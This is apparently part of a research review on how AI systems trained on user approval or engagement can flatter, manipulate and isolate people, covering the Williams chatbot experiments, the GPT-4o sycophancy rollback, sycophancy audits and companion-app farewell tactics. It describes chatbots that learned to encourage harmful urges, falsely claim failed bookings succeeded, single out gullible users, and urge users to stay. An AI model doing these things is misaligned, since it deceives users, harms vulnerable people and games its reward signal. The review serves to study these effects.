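The loneliness result needs some caution because fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, and the researchers added the questions about loneliness only after the first wave's six-week survey. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, perhaps because most of their methods left more of the feed in place. People can also feel lonelier without losing any contact. Even so, this filter would have counted as a success if the system's measure of success had been how little hostility its users saw.

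None of the experiments shows that a ranking system divides people because division would leave it with fewer conflicting demands to satisfy. In most of them, the researchers designed the rankings themselves. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm but did not examine why it had learned to promote some posts over others. Where engagement ranking spreads hostility, the more likely reason is that conflict attracts attention, so ending the conflict would reduce engagement.

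Researchers could test this as they could with Ana and Ben's assistant, by training two copies of a ranking system on users' satisfaction. One copy's satisfaction score would fall whenever friends' wishes conflicted, for example when one friend wanted to share political posts that another did not want to see. The other copy's score would leave out those conflicts. Researchers would then assign each circle of friends to one copy and count how often the friends still wrote to each other.

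## Training a chatbot on user approval

In the feed experiments, researchers mostly chose the rankings themselves and measured the effects on people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead rewarded chatbots for their users' approval and recorded what the chatbots learned to do.

Developers usually pay people to judge a model's answers, but users rate them for free. A company may also expect a chatbot with better ratings to attract more use.

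### Rewarding the best-rated conversations

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to a batch of messages, usually 160 for each kind of conversation.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, which makes ten of each.
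4. Training makes replies like the first ten more likely and replies like the last ten less likely.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need people to compare two answers.

| Task | What the simulated user brings | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
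| Booking assistance | A request for a table, room, flight or ticket, which always fails | No mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Doubts about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | The user does it, enjoys it and comes back pleased | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that hints at the user's politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

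Before training, the model tended to agree with users' politics but rarely caused problems outside some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four tasks and then became more extreme. In the worst therapy topics, the chatbot eventually gave harmful replies to every user who rewarded them.

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly. These 2024 models are small and far weaker than the ones people use now, so the experiment is better evidence about the incentive than about current products.

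### Singling out two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The researchers first simulated only gameable users. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers then added users who rewarded good advice.

The two groups had different rating instructions. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, while the others wanted it to tell them to stop. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

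In an invented example, gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If fewer than half of users are gameable, a chatbot that treats everyone alike gets its highest average rating by being honest. With 2 per cent gameable, that average is 7.90. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can raise the average to 8.02 by encouraging only the gameable users. A developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the change.

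The chatbot also learned to pick out gameable users from cues unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes only hinted at a user's favourite colour, for example by mentioning a lucky red armband. The chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red but not those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than with the notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.

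When the opening messages gave little or no sign of which group a user belonged to, the chatbot relied on the user's response to its first reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. A chatbot that identifies users poorly may therefore also harm people who never rewarded bad advice.

### Advice about a wife and a partner

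None of the tasks was designed to study relationships, but some conversations involved them. The therapy topics included anger, violence and social isolation. In one conversation about anger, a restaurant owner called Mateo says he yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. He knows he is straining his marriage and asks for help to stop.

The researchers tested a chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users on two versions of Mateo that differed only in character traits. It praised the Mateo who was open to feedback for facing the harm he was causing, and offered to look for the causes of his anger. It told the Mateo who believed its advice was infallible that his staff and family were weak, that he should yell at them more often, and that his wife should be more submissive.

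This is wedge-driving, and it went against what Mateo had asked for. But the researchers wrote the matching pair to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often such advice occurred.

In another example, a woman called Timi wanted a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, although she had promised her partner that she would spend less. The chatbot told her to buy it and not to let her partner's concerns hold her back. The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying, and that reasoning included the aim of building a "strong and dependent relationship" with her.

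This is weak evidence of intent, because the instructions required the model to keep asking why it wanted each goal, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this made little sense. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people can find elaborate arguments for what they already want to do.

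The experiment meets three of the four conditions for showing that a system raises its score by reshaping relationships, at least for advice like that given to Mateo. The simulated ratings rewarded divisive advice, the chatbot gave it, and the chatbot behaved differently before training, which suggests that the ratings were the reason. The fourth condition, that relationships actually change, is not met because Mateo and his wife are not real people.

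Therapy conversations also ended after one reply, and Mateo's wife never rated anything, so the ratings rewarded the chatbot only for its advice, not for any separation that might follow. The experiment therefore supports the concern that flattery can damage relationships as a side effect, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to separate people so that fewer of their wishes conflict.

The action-advice task comes closer to that, because the chatbot gained from what users did between its replies. If the risky action had been cancelling dinner with a brother, and users had come back pleased with their free evening, the same training would probably have taught the chatbot to encourage cancelling. To test whether the chatbot would separate people for a later gain, researchers could let Mateo's wife use it and rate it too. They would also need a more stable training method, since conversations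 of up to ten steps made training too unstable to show whether longer horizons increase harm.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

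| Model | Sycophancy when answering questions | Sycophancy when judging users' work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2 per cent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model trained with safety data looks safer than the original by these scores, though it still encouraged harmful urges. The model that singled out 2 per cent of its users scores about the same as the original. The tests consist of quiz questions, poems and half-finished sentences, none of which would identify a user as gameable. A company would be more likely to find the problem by inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of users in its training data.

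The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced harm, but none worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings that had failed, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of wanting them. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring.

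A similar filter would probably catch the advice that Mateo should yell at his wife, but it might well miss a remark that she seems a little controlling.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

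OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with changes involving memory and more recent data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

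A hypothetical example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. With 80 per cent of the weight on the main signal and 20 per cent on user ratings, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights change to 60 and 40 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

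The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please the users who gave them.

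Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to try some versions on volunteers first. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

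Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a single rating, but it still measures only the user's view. A man may be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees that his sister is selfish, and the measure will not include her view.

### Whether simulated users exaggerate the problem

Williams and colleagues told some simulated users to reward bad advice, so the chatbot unsurprisingly learned to give it. They point out that a small minority of such users is enough for the chatbot to learn this. They acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works, and that only experiments in real use could show how common the behaviour is.

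The GPT-4o update supports the experiments' finding about the direction of the effect. Real users' ratings probably helped make a widely used model more sycophantic, even though OpenAI combined them with other signals. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The behaviour it described was also milder than that of one experimental chatbot, which told a recovering addict to take heroin.

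Research with real people suggests why the effect might be milder. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. More relationship-seeking versions expressed emotions and showed personal interest in the user, for example. Participants liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best. Training on their ratings would therefore probably stop short of the extreme, whereas the gameable users in the simulation kept rewarding more extreme replies.

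The appeal also faded with time. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings from early conversations would overstate how much people like such a chatbot later, which supports OpenAI's decision to look at longer-term satisfaction. However, people became sadder about ending their conversations as the weeks passed, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, so a company that measured long-term satisfaction by whether people came back might still reward relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues did not train the model on the ratings, so their trial shows what people reward but not what a chatbot would learn from the ratings.

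Newer models can also be manipulative. In a 2026 conference paper, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six models in 13,590 scenarios and report that frontier models manipulate users unprompted in high-trust settings. They varied the models' instructions and incentives but not their training, so their tests can't show whether training on user ratings causes the manipulation.

The GPT-4o update provides no evidence about targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI may have noticed the problem within days partly because the change was general. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a model that flattered only the most susceptible 2 per cent would have flattered 10 million people a week. Everyone else, probably including most of OpenAI's testers, would have received sensible advice.

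## Chatbot advice in quarrels between people

Mateo and his wife were simulated. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often widely used chatbots take the user's side and how such answers affect people in real quarrels.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other developers. They counted how often each model explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do.

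| Material | Number of items | Human approval | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts about quarrels in which readers blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as deceiving or hurting someone | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since a relative increase cannot be calculated from a baseline of zero.

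The human answers to the advice requests were almost all highly rated comments from online forums, with a few from newspaper columnists. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. Readers said the poster should have taken the rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

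Human approval of the forum posts is zero because the researchers picked only posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, so a model could disagree with the forum only in the poster's favour. The approval rates for the other two sets leave out answers that took no clear position. For the advice requests, the typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 answers. A chatbot that rarely judges people could therefore still get a high approval rate from the few answers in which it does.

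### What one conversation changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four forum posts, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

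In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. They discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after criticism. Trust is scored from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

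| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
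| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions about apologising, acting to improve matters, and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, willingness was about 10 per cent lower after approval. A warm tone did not change this effect. People trusted the advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. The effect was stronger for people who considered the adviser objective.

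Both chatbots in the live experiment took a side, however. The critical chatbot blamed every user, although the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault. Some of the apologies it encouraged may have been undeserved. Criticism may have raised people's willingness to make up, so the difference of 0.49 points doesn't show how far approval alone lowers it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval.

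### Why users' approval favours the divisive answer

This is the closest evidence so far that an assistant might turn people against each other. Users give higher ratings to the answers that make them less willing to repair a relationship, so a company that trains its chatbot on those ratings would tend to reinforce such answers. The lasting quarrel would be a side effect, as in Ana and Ben's case.

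The approving chatbot also said less about the other person in the quarrel. It encouraged users to consider that person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages, while the critical chatbot did so much more often (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). This difference may explain part of the effect, although the researchers did not vary it separately.

A woman can be sure she was right in a quarrel with her mother and still trust her and be fond of her. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flattery makes people more hostile, using 1,099 participants. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The evidence on single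 conversations therefore suggests that flattery may keep people from mending a quarrel, but not that it makes them more hostile.

It is also uncertain how much of this behaviour comes from training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. On a test of social situations, the models scored between 74.5 and 83.9 per cent before any training on preferred answers. That training then raised one model's score by 4 points and slightly lowered the other two. The models seem to have learned much of their sycophancy from example conversations used earlier in training. A company could therefore remove ratings from live users and still have a chatbot that takes the user's side. This doesn't contradict what happened with GPT-4o, where OpenAI added such ratings.

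### When both people ask

A chatbot usually hears only one account of a quarrel. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all the conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. In a common pattern, Claude agreed outright, on the user's word alone, that the other person was in the wrong.

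Users also pushed back against Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, sycophancy appeared in 18 per cent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 per cent of those where they did not. These rates are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Anthropic used a Claude model to check whole conversations for several kinds of excessive agreement and praise.

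Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, counted how often a model told both people in a quarrel that they were not at fault when both asked. They took 1,000 forum posts in which readers had sided with the poster, and paired each with the same story told by the other person. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues.

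DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both people in 82.3 per cent of the pairs through its API, the connection that programmers use, but in 43.0 per cent in the consumer app. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both people more often in the app, by 24.2 percentage points. When Klem and Peters combined this test with three other measures, such as softened criticism, the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all more sycophantic than their APIs. Most researchers test models through APIs, so they may underestimate how often chatbots tell ordinary users they are right.

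Suppose Ana and Ben quarrel about the car, and each separately asks the same assistant who was wrong. If it tells each of them that they weren't at fault, each will wait for the other to apologise. Both may also rate the assistant highly, so it would score well for advice that made their quarrel harder to settle.

The test was limited because the models had to give a bare verdict and could not ask for the other side of the story. The two accounts may also emphasise different facts, so a fair-minded person who judged each one separately might sometimes clear both people too. But models do seem to adjust their judgments to the listener. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models gave more agreeable or less committed verdicts when they answered the user than when they judged the same behaviour independently.

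Longer conversations can make the problem worse. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of advice about romantic relationships, first answers differed only modestly when a story was retold from the opposite perspective, but the difference grew in later replies. GPT-5 Mini became considerably more likely to endorse the user's moral position as the conversation went on, while Gemini 3 Flash changed much less.

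Cheng and colleagues ran their audit between March and August 2025, so newer models might have behaved better. The 2026 tests still found the problem in newer models, but its size varied greatly between products.

### Three weeks of agreement

One conversation can't show how advice changes a person's social life. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, point to the main experiment on this question, which is part of the work by Ibrahim and colleagues. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with a chatbot or belonged to a control group without one. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot users to one of three versions of GPT-4o:

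- a sycophantic version that supported the user's views
- a neutral version that offered several perspectives and took no side
- a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning

Each person with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns. The researchers picked topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory from one conversation to the next.

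| Outcome, sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | Result | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 lower |
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 smaller |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 lower |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 lower |

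A difference of 0.20 standard deviations is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers had also registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs replication more than their main results do.

Vecchione and colleagues say the experiment shows a "measurable displacement of close personal relationships" as preferred sources of advice, which somewhat overstates the result. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, but the researchers did not find that they spent less time with anyone. Someone can become more willing to ask a chatbot for advice without asking friends or family less often.

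Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged each other. People felt 0.56 points less understood by the neutral chatbot than by other people, but only 0.13 points less understood by the sycophantic one. The smaller this gap was, the less satisfied people tended to be with their social lives, and the gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. The same people did not feel less understood by those around them, so the gap was smaller because they felt more understood by the chatbot.

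A shorter experiment in the same paper shows how this might begin. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people predicted how raising it with someone they would normally confide in would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a partner.

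If people act on such feelings, they may bring fewer problems to their friends, who would then have fewer chances to disagree with them. In Stanford's account of the audit and experiments (2026), Myra Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Three weeks is too short to test that, or to tell whether the effects would grow, level off or disappear as people got used to the chatbot.

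Some people who confide in a chatbot would not otherwise have had a good conversation with a friend. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people who already used general chatbots for emotional support, some of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants reported that one-sided validation had distorted their view of things. But many had turned to the chatbot because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends with constant complaints. For most of them, it filled gaps in their support rather than replacing anyone.

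### Whether a friend would be more honest

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by the biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioning the audit's comparison with humans. Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not capture how people behave in real social situations, where they probably flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

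In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human comparison is perfect, since people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. They had chosen judges with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. They had also obtained similar results when the judges were paid online workers. They wrote that it remains an open question whether close friends would be more or less critical than these strangers.

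The effect of a chatbot's advice on a relationship depends heavily on what a friend would have said instead. If a man's best friend would also have told him that his brother was being selfish, asking a chatbot changes little. But a friend may know the brother and may have to sit between them at a wedding. A friend who takes sides also risks something if the man's story turns out to be false, while a chatbot does not.

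Another objection is that people may not act on their intentions. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise, but did not check later whether they had. Their closest measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined quarrel. After a critical reply, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. That is a large difference, but nobody received the messages, so writing them had no consequences. Pride, fear and the other person's mood all affect whether someone apologises in a real quarrel.

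Even if researchers observed a real apology, they would learn about only one side. These experiments collected no responses from the other person in the quarrel. A better test would be to recruit both people, give one of them a chatbot, and ask both a month later whether they were speaking to each other.

### Making room for the other person's view

Warning users does not seem to be enough. The labels tested in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* barely changed how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. People also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot when they saw the labels, which may be why its advice still swayed them.

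Letting users choose is unlikely to help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, rather than that its advice was more useful. A company that switched to a more balanced chatbot might therefore lose users to a competitor that didn't.

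Training can reduce the problem. Anthropic wrote practice conversations based on the ways users pressed Claude to take their side, and had another copy of the model grade the replies against the company's guidelines. It then had new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also made other changes between the two models, so it could not say how much of the improvement came from this training.

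Another method hides from the model which person is the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 60 invented disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, loans and dirty dishes. Both parties' accounts of each dispute were provided, based on the same facts. The model could pass the question to a copy of itself that did not know which party was the user, and it mostly accepted the copy's decision. This prevents bias towards the user, but in an ordinary chat the copy would still have only the user's version of events, without any facts the user left out.

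For that reason, a chatbot may do better to ask questions before it gives an opinion. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* proposes both an interview style, in which the model helps users reason through the situation, and answers that include several perspectives, but it tested neither. The neutral chatbot in the three-week experiment came closest to testing the second idea, and its users ended up slightly more satisfied with their social lives than users of the sycophantic one. But the two chatbots differed in several ways, so the benefit may not have come from including the other person's perspective.

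Raising the absent person's perspective can also be risky. The woman whose AI suggested that her parents were probably worried about her had good reason to talk to them again, but someone with a violent partner might take a similar suggestion as a reason to apologise and stay. A chatbot has some chance of telling these cases apart if it asks what happened, but not if it automatically defends the absent person.

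## Companion apps and their users' other relationships

A *companion app* is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters created by users. A companion app can take up evenings that Ana would otherwise spend with Ben, even if it never takes sides in their quarrels.

Unlike the assistant in the siblings' example, a companion app usually serves one person, so it has no conflicting demands to get rid of. But most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, add-ons or advertising, and their makers gain when users spend longer in the app. They would therefore gain from users' dependence on the app, and from their isolation too if isolated people chat more.

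### What the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found users saying goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations in three collections of chat records, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, and the app can still send one more message.

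The researchers tested how six widely downloaded apps respond to that message. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. Manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, presented the companion as hurt, pressed for an answer, carried on as if the user had not said goodbye, or described the companion holding the user back.

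| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish average 37.4 per cent. The paper's summary applies this figure to all 1,200 farewells, but with Flourish included the average would be 31.2 per cent. The summary also calls the farewells real, although they came from a simulated user.

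Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. It was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that an app's purpose influences how it behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and the commercial apps differed widely. Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertising, but Chai's replies were manipulative less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz's.

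The audit doesn't show where the behaviour came from. A company might have trained its model to increase time spent in the app, or instructed it to cling to users. The model might also have learned the behaviour from fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers chose among popular characters, and some of these, such as a jealous vampire, may cling to users because someone wrote them that way.

### Why people stayed

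In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how inclined they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100.

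| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea to stay, since the companion exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

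People stayed longer after every manipulative reply than after a plain goodbye, and about six times as long after the hint. People who got the hint wrote back largely out of curiosity. The other replies also made people angry, and some answered to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra chatting.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it. For example, one person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight.

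The ratings in the last column suggest that a company testing all five replies would have good reason to keep the hint, because the plea and the grabbed arm made people want to quit and the hint did not. An automated system like X-corp's would probably keep it too, even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

Still, the hint gained only 82 seconds, which is too little to end a friendship, and the researchers didn't measure people's other relationships. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond. Guilt had no effect on people who had just met Jessie, but it might work on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years.

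### Trials that lasted days or weeks

Researchers have to follow users for longer to find out whether chatbots change people's social lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, had people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave people five days of conversations about their relationships. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it. Kirk and colleagues also measured people's social lives in the trial where they made a model more or less relationship-seeking, as did Ibrahim and colleagues in their three-week trial of sycophancy.

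| Trial | People | Length | What differed between groups | Social outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and the topic of conversation | Slightly less loneliness and slightly less socialising across all groups |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | How relationship-seeking the model was | No detectable effect on loneliness and social connection |
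| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | With sycophancy rather than neutrality, less satisfaction with social contact but no less time with others |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | What the model knew about the user | Less comfort asking people for advice in two of three groups |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Less loneliness and more contact in person after 14 days without AI |

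All the participants were adults, and the trials tested general assistants, or versions of them that the researchers had adjusted, rather than commercial companion apps. Most of the trials compared one kind of chatbot with another, so they can show whether a warmer or more flattering chatbot is worse than a plainer one, but not whether people would be better off with neither.

Every participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial had a chatbot, which limits what the overall changes can show. As Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the season might explain why people became less lonely and socialised less. Participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average.

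The differences between the randomly assigned groups are more informative. At the same amount of daily use, people who typed to ChatGPT ended up slightly lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than people who talked to it, though voice lost these advantages among heavy users. This is surprising because the text version seemed more supportive of human contact. Automated classifiers found reminders of the value of human connection in 23 per cent of its messages and suggestions of social activities in about 15 per cent. The study didn't vary these reminders separately, so they may have helped a little, but not enough to make text the better option.

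In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues combined people's answers about loneliness and social connection into one score for social health. The score was 0.04 standard deviations better with the relationship-seeking versions than with the colder ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Any average harm from the warmth itself was therefore probably tiny over four weeks of short conversations. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions became more interested in having AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100, even though those versions had not measurably improved their social health.

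The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the warmth. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once that month. The politics group was doing better than these people, and the emotional group was doing about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. The comparison with the single-conversation group is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation.

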